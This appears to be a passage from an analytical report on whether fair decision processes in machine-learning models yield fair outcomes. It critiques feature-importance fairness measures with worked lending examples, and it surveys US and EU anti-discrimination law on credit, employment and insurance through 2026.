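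In one dataset, the six features came in three nearly identical pairs, and the formula used all six. Integrated gradients gave high importance to both features in each pair. LOCO, which removes a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, gave hardly any importance to any of them, because the other feature in the pair supplied nearly the same information. In another dataset, built from chains like the one from schooling to income, a Shapley method based on accuracy did worse than all the other methods. It gave importance to features that added nothing once the last feature in the chain was available.

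The pairs resemble a protected attribute and a close proxy. LOCO's result shows why a bank's model may have relied on sex even if dropping that feature hardly changes the model's accuracy.

None of the ten datasets has a protected attribute, so they don't test the fairness measures themselves. Wang and colleagues' experiment with hand-set weights comes closest to testing them, but it used only logistic regression and varied only the weight on the protected attribute. A harder test could start from the bank with two formulas. Income would have a weight of $0.5 + g$ for men and $0.5 - g$ for women, and schooling would have $2.5 - 5g$ for men and $2.5 + 5g$ for women. The bank would use one formula for everybody at $g = 0$ and the original two formulas at $g = 0.3$.

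A sound measure's score should worsen steadily as $g$ rises and stay roughly the same when the tester changes only the number of applicants, the groups' average incomes or the closeness of the matches. The calculations above suggest that GPF-FAE would fail when the number of applicants changes, GCIG when the average incomes change and CEC when the matches get worse. EDiff should do better on all three, but it would drop to zero if the tester replaced sex with a near-perfect proxy. The tester could then train a neural network to imitate the bank, run it on many applicants to confirm that it follows the same rule, and repeat the tests on the network.

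## Whether a fair process produces fair outcomes

Even if an auditor could verify perfectly that a model treats every group alike, the model could still approve one group five times as often as another, because people's features may differ between groups. This matters to anyone who supports process rules in the hope of fair outcomes.

### Equal treatment with unequal results

A lender scores everybody by $12 + 2x$, where $x$ is a rating of the applicant's credit history, and approves anyone who scores at least 16. An applicant therefore needs a rating of at least 2. Ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but they average 3 in group A and 1 in group B. If $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, its approval rate is

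$$P(x \ge 2) = \Phi(\bar{x} - 2),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This gives $\Phi(1) = 84\%$ for group A and $\Phi(-1) = 16\%$ for group B. The lender gives group membership no weight and gives credit history the same weight for everyone, yet the gap in approval rates is 68 percentage points.

To approve both groups at the same rate, the lender needs a cut-off 4 points higher for group A than for group B. With cut-offs of 18 and 14, it approves half of each group. But an applicant with a rating of 2 scores 16 in either group, so the lender now refuses that applicant in group A and approves them in group B. It could make the same decisions by keeping the cut-off at 16 for both groups and scoring everyone by $14 + 2x - 4s$, where $s$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The car insurer got the same formula by applying counterfactual fairness, and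 it puts a weight of minus 4 on group membership.

Comparing error rates doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose applicants repay if their rating plus some luck comes to at least 2, where luck averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Then 76% of group A and 24% of group B would repay. With a single cut-off of 16, the lender approves 93% of the applicants in group A who would repay but only 45% of those in group B, because more of those in group B have low ratings and repay through luck the lender can't foresee. The approval gap of 68 points is also wider than the repayment gap of 52, because a cut-off turns modest differences in people's chances into a yes or a no. A model can therefore widen a gap while applying the same rule to everyone.

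Whether the approval rates of 84% and 16% are unfair depends on why the ratings differ. If the ratings are accurate, the lender is responding to a real difference in risk, although past injustice may have caused that difference. If the credit bureau failed to record many of group B's repaid debts, the lender is passing on the bureau's mistake to every applicant in the group. The approval rates and the weights are the same in both cases.

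### Accepted features and small gaps

The most encouraging evidence comes from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who compared models trained on different sets of features from the Florida and New York data. For each model, they added the gap in false-positive rates between white and non-white people to the gap in false-negative rates, giving a total between 0 and 2. The total was small for models that most people accepted, but ranged from small to large for models that few people accepted. Equal error rates therefore did not show that people would accept the features a model used.

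The researchers attribute the pattern to the widely accepted features carrying very little information about race. They warn that accepted features could be closely related to race in other data, and the pattern would not hold there. The lender above is an example, since most people would probably accept the use of credit history.

Part of the pattern also follows automatically from using fewer features. The only model that everyone is sure to accept uses no features. It makes the same prediction for every person, so it has no gap in error rates between groups, but it is useless. Models with one or two features have less scope to treat groups differently than models with nine.

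The scale also makes some fairly large gaps look small. Wang and colleagues trained a network on three features of the Florida data that were only weakly correlated with race. It passed their process test, GPF-FAE, with a perfect rating of 1.0, but its two error-rate gaps averaged 0.149, which is above their limit of 0.10. On Grgić-Hlača's scale the total would be about 0.3 out of 2, which is near the fair end. (The two papers divide people by race slightly differently, so this comparison is approximate.)

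#### Networks that passed the process test

That network was one of nine that Wang and colleagues built to be procedurally fair. Seven had approval gaps below 0.10, and the exceptions were the Florida network, at 0.182, and one trained on Dutch census data, at 0.140. The networks used features that had little correlation with the protected attribute, and a model with such features will usually approve both groups at similar rates however it weighs the features. The seven small gaps are therefore better evidence about the choice of features than about the effect of a fair process.

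Whether a fair process produces fair outcomes can depend on how outcomes are measured. On the synthetic dataset, the network's approval gap was only 0.015, but its average error-rate gap was 0.119. The formula that generated the data made people in one group more likely to have a favourable true label, even when their other features were the same. The network ignored group membership, so it approved both groups at almost the same rate, but its error rates differed between them.

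All nine networks built to be unfair had approval gaps above 0.10, but the researchers had adjusted the data or the training for six of them to widen the gap. The unfair network for Adult, the American income data, passed both error-rate tests, with gaps of 0.099 and 0.089, even though its process rating was only 0.012.

The ordinary Florida network is the best real example of a fair process with unequal outcomes. Nobody adjusted it to be fair or unfair, and race was one of its inputs. It passed the process test with a rating of 0.619, but its predicted reoffending rates for Black defendants and others differed by 0.239, while the actual rates in the data differed by only 0.132. The network may have widened the gap as the lender's cut-off did, by turning moderate differences in risk into yes-or-no predictions.

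### Training for one kind of fairness

If a fair process leads to fair outcomes, training a network to treat groups alike should shrink the gap between them. The follow-up by Wang's group, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, tests this on seven datasets. For each person in the training data, the researchers find the most similar person in the other group and compare the two people's importance scores. They then add the average difference to the usual prediction error:

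$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_j \big|e_{ij} - e'_{ij}\big|.$$

Here $k$ is the number of matched pairs, $e_{ij}$ and $e'_{ij}$ are the scores of feature $j$ for the two people in pair $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. During training they score each feature by the model's sensitivity to it, and they use SHAP, which is slower, only for the final test. Training takes 8.6 seconds on average, about twice as long as usual.

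| Dataset | Process rating | Gap in favourable predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
| Florida reoffending | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Law school | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Bank marketing (resampled) | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 | 86.2% → 83.0% |
| Credit card default (resampled) | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 | 79.7% → 79.5% |
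| KDD census income (resampled) | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 | 94.0% → 92.8% |
| Synthetic | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
| Average | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

The average gap fell by about a third, and the gap fell on six of the seven datasets. This supports the idea that a fairer process helps, but the size of the effect is doubtful. In the three resampled datasets, the original gaps were only 0.034 to 0.076, and the researchers widened them by resampling people with favourable labels from the advantaged group. This makes group membership predict the label even among people with the same features. Equal treatment can remove this kind of gap, so these datasets were bound to suit the method.

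Results were mixed on the three real datasets that the researchers did not alter. On Adult income, the gap fell slightly, but a penalty six times as strong reduced it to 0.055. On the Florida data, it rose slightly, perhaps because the ordinary network already treated the groups similarly and there was little bias to remove. The gap fell sharply on the law school data, but this may be because the retrained network predicted that nearly everyone would pass the bar exam. According to Germino and colleagues, about eight students in these data pass for every one who fails, so predicting that everyone will pass is right about 89% of the time and produces no gap. The retrained network was right 89.5% of the time.

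#### When the data contain no group differences

The follow-up also concludes that a fair process applied to unbiased data gives fair outcomes. To get "unbiased" data from six real datasets, the researchers used an existing method that rewrites people's records to hide their group. Networks trained on the rewritten records had gaps of 0.053 or less. But if the records contain no trace of a person's group, no model can favour either group, whatever its process. The researchers found this when they tried and failed to train unfair networks on the rewritten records.

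The researchers had to put group information back. One way they did this was to assign everyone at random to one of two invented groups, so that the groups differed in nothing else, and train networks to treat the groups differently. The resulting gaps in outcomes between the groups ranged from 0.206 to 0.466, which shows that an unfair process can create unequal outcomes by itself.

The paper also concludes that an unfair process influences outcomes more than biased data does. This isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers chose how unfair to make the networks. The conclusion also doesn't hold on every dataset. With biased synthetic data and a fair process the gap was 0.222, whereas with unbiased synthetic data and an unfair process it was 0.124. On the Florida data, a fair process left a gap of 0.261, and training the network to be unfair raised it only to 0.284. The paper also uses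 "biased" loosely, for any dataset in which one group has more favourable labels, whether or not the labels are accurate.

#### Training for equal outcomes

In the opposite experiment, the researchers used three established methods to equalise the rates of favourable predictions across groups. All three narrowed the gaps considerably, but the process ratings stayed close to zero. On the Florida and law school data, the new networks failed the process test that the ordinary ones had passed. The importance scores for the protected attribute now favoured the disadvantaged group.

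We would expect this from the lender example. If two groups have different ratings, the lender can equalise approvals only by favouring the group with lower ratings or by relying less on the ratings. The researchers set the weight on the protected attribute by hand in a logistic regression. At a weight of zero, the process rating was close to 1, but a gap in outcomes remained. As they moved the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank almost to nothing and then reopened in the other direction, while the process rating fell throughout.

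The researchers would rather remove the bias from the data first and then train the model by a fair process, so that both are fair. This would work well for the credit bureau's missing records, because correcting them makes the ratings more accurate. If the ratings are already accurate, adjusting them only moves the unequal treatment to an earlier step. The lender could subtract each group's average from its members' ratings and then apply one cut-off to everybody. An applicant with a rating of 2 would become minus 1 in group A and plus 1 in group B, and the decisions would be the same as with cut-offs of 18 and 14. An auditor who examined only the final model would not see the unequal treatment.

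### Equal outcomes for different reasons

A fair process can produce unequal outcomes, and methods that equalise outcomes may make the process less fair. Germino and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with five such methods on nine datasets. They concluded that some of the five did worse than the ordinary network at basing decisions on the same reasons across groups. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, including three of their own, and lower is better. EDiff compares the feature importance scores of people who differ only in the protected attribute, and GPF-FAE compares those of similar people from different groups.

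| Method | Equal approval rates | EDiff | GPF-FAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.59 | 6.05 | 4.72 |
| Constraints during training | 3.91 | 6.96 | 4.57 |
| Separate cut-offs after training | 3.67 | 5.10 | 5.38 |
| Repairing the data before training | 6.50 | 5.12 | 4.74 |
| Training against an adversary that guesses the group | 6.43 | 7.45 | 6.77 |
| Relabelling the protected attribute | 6.13 | 5.47 | 4.47 |

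Three of the five methods did better than the ordinary network on EDiff, and two did worse. Only the constraints and the separate cut-offs ranked much better than the ordinary network on equal approval rates. The constraints did worse than the ordinary network on EDiff and slightly better on GPF-FAE, while the separate cut-offs did the reverse. The table therefore doesn't show that equalising outcomes generally makes a model's reasons less equal.

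A second comparison by the same researchers suggests that each aim can help the other a little. Among eight networks trained for different combinations of aims, the one trained only for accuracy had an average rank of 6.67 on equal approval rates. Adding equal reasons as a training aim improved this to 5.65, nearly as good as the 5.33 from adding equal approval rates instead. Adding equal approval rates also improved the average rank on EDiff from 7.28 to 6.11. Ranks don't measure the size of these improvements, but the results are evidence against the idea that the two aims usually conflict.

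Germino and colleagues use two law school models to illustrate the difference between the aims. Both models had gaps in predicted pass rates of less than 0.003, but one had an EDiff of 0.03 and the other 0.43. They argue that a law school using the second model would require better grades from women than from men. But they also say this model marks men down for their sex, so it isn't clear which group faces the higher standard. The two models were the best and worst from a single trial. Small gaps are also easy to achieve when nearly everyone passes.

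#### A weak correlation

Popoola and Sheppard looked for a correlation between unequal reasons and unequal error rates. They measured unequal reasons with GCIG, which compares a person with the average member of each group. Across 140 models (seven training methods on four datasets, with five splits of each), the correlation was 0.244, so differences in error-rate gaps accounted for about 6% of the variation in GCIG. They conclude that the two kinds of fairness are largely distinct.

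The correlation varied across datasets, from 0.383 on German credit and 0.263 on bank marketing to −0.018 on Adult income and −0.117 on the Florida data. Only the German credit correlation was statistically significant. One of the seven methods, the paper's own, trains for both kinds of fairness at once. It had the lowest average on both measures on German credit, so it probably accounts for some of the correlation there. On other datasets it may have weakened the correlation, because it cut GCIG sharply but left the error-rate gap almost unchanged.

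Florida accounts for 35 of the 140 models, and its figures deserve little trust. Five of the seven methods had the same average error-rate gap (0.023) and the same F1 (0.967), which suggests that they made nearly the same predictions. Outcomes that hardly vary can't show a meaningful correlation with anything. An input that contained the correct answer would explain both the similar predictions and the implausibly high F1.

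Even without these problems, a weak correlation could mean either that process and outcome are separate matters or that GCIG is a poor measure of process, since it also responds to differences between the groups' averages.

#### Same decision, different reasons

Popoola and Sheppard's paper on CEC compares pairs of similar people from different groups. On the German credit dataset, an ordinary network gave 68% of people the same decision as their counterparts but for different reasons. That share was about 90% for three methods meant to equalise error rates and 17% for the researchers' own method. Ordinary fairness methods seem to hide a great deal of unequal treatment.

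But those three methods didn't equalise outcomes on German credit. Their error-rate gaps were 0.339, 0.182 and 0.212, compared with 0.210 for the ordinary network. They also separated good risks from bad poorly, with AUCs of 0.512, 0.569 and 0.620, where guessing gives 0.5.

The three methods' reasons were slightly more equal than the ordinary network's, with average CEC scores between 0.536 and 0.547 compared with 0.559 (lower is better). The ordinary network used different reasons for over 90% of people, including about 24% who also got a different decision from their match. The three methods mainly moved people from this 24% into the group with matching decisions but different reasons, which Popoola and Sheppard call hidden bias. The share of hidden bias therefore rose, although the reasoning had hardly changed and the decisions had become more consistent.

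The Adult income dataset provides a better example. Training with constraints cut the error-rate gap from 0.124 to 0.048 and the approval gap from 0.180 to 0.112, but the average CEC score rose from 0.478 to 0.600, and the share of people given the same decision for different reasons rose from 68% to 93%. Imperfect matching inflates both shares, but it affects both networks, so the increase still suggests that outcomes can become more equal while the reasons for them become less equal. The other two methods widened the error-rate gap on this dataset.

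Popoola and Sheppard's own network did well on both fair process and fair outcomes. On German credit, its error-rate gap was 0.018 and its approval gap 0.009. But its F1 score of 0.815 is close to the 0.824 a bank would get by approving everyone, so it may have reached equal outcomes partly by refusing very few people. On Adult income, it halved the error-rate gap to 0.062 and left only 1% of people in the hidden-bias category. One network can therefore improve both kinds of fairness, but because training separately penalized unequal error rates, these results don't show that equal reasons caused the equal outcomes.

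### Old data and no systems in use

The six papers rely on the same few datasets. Five use the Adult income data, which come from the 1994 American census, and five use the Florida records, which cover one county in 2013 and 2014. When several papers agree, the reason may therefore be quirks in the data they share. Some datasets are also very small. The diabetes dataset in Germino's comparison has only 173 records for 272 features.

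Several of the tasks don't involve a decision. The Adult data are used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the Dutch census data are used to predict whether someone has a prestigious job. No institution grants or refuses either of these on the basis of a prediction, so it is unclear how an equal rate of "favourable" predictions would benefit anyone.

Researchers also mostly tested their own measures and training methods. A network trained to improve a measure will usually score well on it. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalties and sometimes altered the data. Germino, however, used GPF-FAE, which another team had designed.

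None of the six papers tests a system that a bank, court or employer was using. In the CEC paper, researchers trained their own models on real American mortgage records from 2024. Researchers also trained new models on the Florida records instead of testing COMPAS, the tool the authorities there had used. A lender could run a more useful test by scoring the same applicants with its current model and one trained to treat groups alike, then comparing approvals and later repayments. It would still not know whether the people both models refused would have repaid, unless it approved some of them at random.

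The switch to a race-free formula in American kidney medicine comes closer to a field test, because doctors were using the formula. But Black patients were also given back waiting time they had lost, so the rise in their transplants can't show how large the increase would have been from the race-free formula alone.

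## What the law says about inputs and their weights

American courts dealt with uniform rules that produce unequal results long before anyone trained a neural network to apply such rules. They use two doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more without adequate justification.

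The second doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had no evidence that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the appeals court had found no discriminatory purpose.

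Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. Workers must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the workers win if they identify an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it.

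Suppose an employer uses the lender's formula, $12 + 2x$, with $x$ now a test result, and accepts 84% of group A and 16% of group B. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and group B's rate is about a fifth of group A's. But the employer can keep the test if it predicts how well people do the job and nobody can suggest a better one. Disparate impact is quite different from demographic parity, because a gap only triggers an inquiry into whether the features' influence is justified.

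### When fixing one problem causes the other

The 1991 law also forbids an employer who discovers such a gap from lowering the cut-off for group B. Employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to government employment offices that had ranked candidates only against others of their own racial group. Lipton and colleagues found that separate cut-offs equalised results with the smallest loss of accuracy, but an American employer can't lawfully use them on a hiring test.

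Both doctrines applied to New Haven, Connecticut, when it held promotion exams for firefighters in 2003. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, only white candidates were eligible for the lieutenant vacancies. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

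The majority held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would lose a disparate-impact case, and the gap in pass rates wasn't enough. But the Court left employers free to consider race while designing a test, before anyone takes it. A company that compares several hiring models on past data and picks one with a small gap is therefore probably safer than one that withdraws a model after seeing whom it rejected. This distinction is harder to apply when a company retrains its model every few months, because it uses data from each round of applicants to design the next version.

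### What an American lender may put in a score

Credit law has more specific rules about inputs. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) originally banned discrimination based on sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies these bans to scoring by barring lenders, with limited exceptions, from taking a prohibited attribute into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

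Age is the main exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it as a predictor, as long as the system doesn't count age against applicants who are 62 or older. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's revised *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows no other prohibited attribute as a variable.

A lender may use separate formulas for different age groups. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a system with one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everybody older does not count as scoring age. If the system divides older applicants more finely, it does count as scoring age, and the lender must make sure that it gives no negative value to elderly applicants as a class.

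This arrangement is the same as our first bank's, except that it uses age instead of sex. Two applicants with the same income and schooling can get different scores because one is 28 and the other is 35. Using sex this way is illegal, even for the pair whose importance score for sex was zero, because the regulation prohibits taking sex into account at all.

Under the rule, Pope and Sydnor's averaging method may not be legal either. The method uses sex as a variable to set the other weights, though a lender could argue that it never judges an applicant by sex. The lender would also need data on applicants' race or sex, and Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking for it outside mortgage applications.

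### Reasons for refusal

A lender that refuses an applicant must give the principal reasons or explain that the applicant can request them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

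Under the commentary, a lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of either all applicants or those who only just passed. The lender then reports the largest shortfalls. For a linear model, the shortfall is the importance score $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average input for the chosen group.

Suppose an American bank gives every applicant 0.5 points per $1,000 of income and 2.5 points per year of schooling. It refuses one who earns $44,000 and has 13 years of schooling.

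| Reference group | Average income and schooling | Shortfall for income | Shortfall for schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $50,000 and 14 years | 3 points | 2.5 points |
| Applicants who only just passed | $51,000 and 17 years | 3.5 points | 10 points |

The main reason is income by the first method and schooling by the second, and the bank may use either. The bank would probably report both factors if there were only two, but with 40 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of reference group could determine which reasons the applicant is given.

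The commentary also accepts any other method with substantially similar results, so a lender can comply using importance scores from SHAP or integrated gradients if they meet that condition.

The CFPB had issued stricter guidance in two circulars. In 2022 it warned lenders not to use algorithms so complex that they couldn't give specific reasons for their decisions, and in 2023 it warned them not to tick a reason on the regulation's sample form if it didn't fit the case. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among those withdrawn. The regulation still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

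These notices are a poor way to discover unequal weights. Our first bank refused a woman with an income of £70,000 and 12 years of schooling. If it treats its formulas as two scorecards, it can truthfully give schooling as the reason, and she won't learn that a man with the same file got a loan. If it treats them as one model with sex as a feature, sex is her second-largest shortfall, and the bank would have to admit to using it. The woman in the first pair got her loan, so she would receive no reasons.

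### Is the same decision for different reasons illegal?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that a lender already breaks the law if it makes the same decision about comparable people for different reasons, because this "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA". Their example is a lender that judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, with balanced approval rates between the two groups.

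Both sides can find an argument in the definitions in Regulation B, which appear in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a collection of legal texts. The regulation defines discrimination as treating an applicant "less favorably than other applicants", and a woman who got the same loan on the same terms as a comparable man would struggle to show that. But the Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, which the regulation defines to include standards of creditworthiness, and the lender in the example has different standards for men and women. The lender has also taken sex into account in its scoring, which the rule on inputs forbids even if nobody is denied a loan as a result.

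The claim is therefore sound for a lender that chooses its standards by sex, but not for every model that CEC flags. CEC can also flag a model that holds everyone to the same standard, using a single formula that ignores sex, if the people being compared are imperfectly matched. If the difference comes from a proxy, federal credit law now requires proof that the lender intended the proxy to work that way.

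A high CEC score is more useful as a lead for investigators. The two formulas that approved our first pair for different reasons also refused the woman with £70,000 and approved the man. An investigator who started with the approved pair could find that woman, who would have a straightforward claim.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can't repeal a statute by order, so the doctrine remains in Title VII. It also remains in housing law, including mortgage lending, because the Supreme Court upheld it in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). But federal agencies changed what they enforce. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop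 looking for disparate impact. That autumn, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close pending disparate-impact charges, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The CFPB proposed its revision of Regulation B in November 2025 and adopted it unchanged in April 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, meaning disparate impact. It now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for one. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

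The CFPB reads ECOA as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, based on the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for language about the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind. It found such language in the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits refusing to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise" making one unavailable, because of race. The agency finds no such language in ECOA, which only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" listed characteristics.

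Opponents reasonably reply that the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on property loans and similar transactions, which has no language about consequences either. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide to applying ECOA, and two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. The CFPB answers that the Fair Housing Act has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law didn't allow disparate-impact claims, whereas ECOA has no such exemption. It adds that the two appeals courts never analysed the statute's text. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether ECOA allows these claims, and since 2024 judges haven't had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

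The agency also worries that disparate-impact liability makes lenders consider protected characteristics when they set policies, which is the problem New Haven had. Critics pointed out that the agency gave no examples of this. They also argued that loans differ from promotions because approving one person doesn't usually mean refusing another.

In the insurer's formula $10 + 3x$, driving hours partly stand in for sex, but nobody intended this. Since the revision, a lender with a similar formula would be safe under federal credit law. The law is less clear if the lender's own tests reveal the proxy and it keeps the formula anyway. A regulator might treat that as intentional, even if the lender says it kept the formula because it is accurate. This uncertainty gives lenders a reason not to run the tests.

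The revision also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise be refused. Lenders could previously limit some of these programmes to particular racial groups or to women, but for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for them.

#### Where the rule stands in December 2026

Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date of the revised Regulation B. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first lawsuit challenging the rule in the District of Columbia on 27 May. One of them was SolasAI, which sells software for testing models for discrimination. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the National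 Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The revised rule is in effect, but the courts may still overturn it.

Several states are moving in the opposite direction. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September that civil rights protections remain enforceable. New Jersey also has a new disparate-impact rule. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) describes the industry's complaint that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law bars.

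The federal housing department is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of colour. A coalition of states wrote to the bank in November to oppose the investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### A law that ranks the features

The American laws discussed so far restrict which features a company may use, but California's car insurance law also governs how much each one counts. Proposition 103, which voters narrowly approved in 1988, requires insurers to base premiums on driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in decreasing order of importance. Insurers may add other factors, such as the type of car, if the state's insurance commissioner has approved them and they are substantially related to the risk of loss. Grgić-Hlača's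 surveys let people accept or reject a feature, while California's voters also had a say in how much it should count.

An order of importance requires a way to measure importance, which the voters left to the commissioner. Under the regulations, insurers analyse the factors in sequence, starting with driving record, so that each later factor explains only what the earlier ones left over. They then calculate each factor's weight from its effect on premiums across all their customers. A simplified version of such a weight is the average size of the factor's importance scores:

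$$W_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|,$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the number of dollars that factor $j$ adds to customer $i$'s premium, compared with the average customer.

Suppose 10% of an insurer's customers have caused an accident and pay $600 a year more because of it. The average surcharge is $60, so these drivers are $540 above the average and everyone else is $60 below it. The weight of driving record is the average of these differences, 0.1 × 540 + 0.9 × 60 = $108. Half the customers drive a lot and pay $300 more than the other half, so everyone is $150 away from the average and mileage weighs $150. An accident raises a driver's premium by twice as much as high mileage does, but mileage has the larger weight, so the insurer has the order wrong.

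To comply, the insurer can raise the accident surcharge above $833 (called pumping) or reduce the price difference for mileage below $216 (called tempering). If the original prices matched expected costs, either adjustment makes some customers subsidise others. Compliance also depends on the mix of customers. If 20% of them had caused accidents, driving record would weigh $192 and the original prices would comply.

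The longest dispute has been about location, which predicts claims well but also correlates with income and race. Regulations from the 1990s required insurers to compare the three mandatory factors with the average weight of the optional ones, so an insurer could weight location heavily and balance it with several light factors. Civil rights and consumer groups challenged this method, but a California appeals court upheld it in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation v. Low* (2000). In 2006, Commissioner John Garamendi required each optional factor to weigh less than years of driving experience. Insurers objected that rural drivers would subsidise urban ones.

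Another dispute was about discounts for drivers who had stayed insured without a break, with any company. The legislature allowed these discounts in 2003, but an appeals court struck the law down in 2005 because Proposition 103 protects previously uninsured drivers. Voters rejected similar proposals in 2010 and 2012.

Ranking the features did not remove protected attributes. Sex was an approved optional factor until the commissioner banned it in 2019, so insurers could charge men and women different prices as long as its weight was low enough.

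### Insurance prices after Test-Achats

The European Union had removed sex from individual insurance prices six years earlier. A 2004 directive banned sex-based differences in individuals' premiums, but it let member states opt out where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the opt-out. On 1 March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Without disputing the statistics, the judges reasoned that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of treating men and women equally.

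The directive restricts the effect of sex on each person's premium, which gives insurers more freedom than Regulation B gives lenders. It seems to allow both the averaging method and discrimination-free pricing, because under either one a man and a woman with the same driving hours pay the same price.

The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment also cover proxies. Insurers may use a factor that correlates with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. For example, they can charge more for a large engine even if men drive more powerful cars, but they can't use a driver's height or weight as a substitute for sex. Driving hours would clearly pass this test whether the pricing formula is $10 + 3x$ or $12 + 2x$, so the guidelines don't settle whether an extra hour should add £3 or £2 to the premium.

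There is some evidence that insurers turned to substitutes for gender. McDonald (2015), in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'*, found signs that British car insurance quotes for young drivers rose in male-dominated occupations relative to female-dominated ones. The Guardian reported in 2017 that the gap between men's and women's average annual premiums had grown from under £30 before the ban to about £100.

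Proxies alone are unlikely to explain a wider gap, because even perfect proxies would only have restored the original gap. Changes in repair costs, in the cars people drove or in who bought insurance probably contributed. Comparing average premiums can't separate these causes, so McDonald's comparison of occupations is better evidence about proxies.

### Explaining and checking decisions in Europe

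The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated that person's finances inadequate.

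The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that person can understand. Giving the person a formula isn't enough. The judges suggested that a company might comply by showing how different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see.

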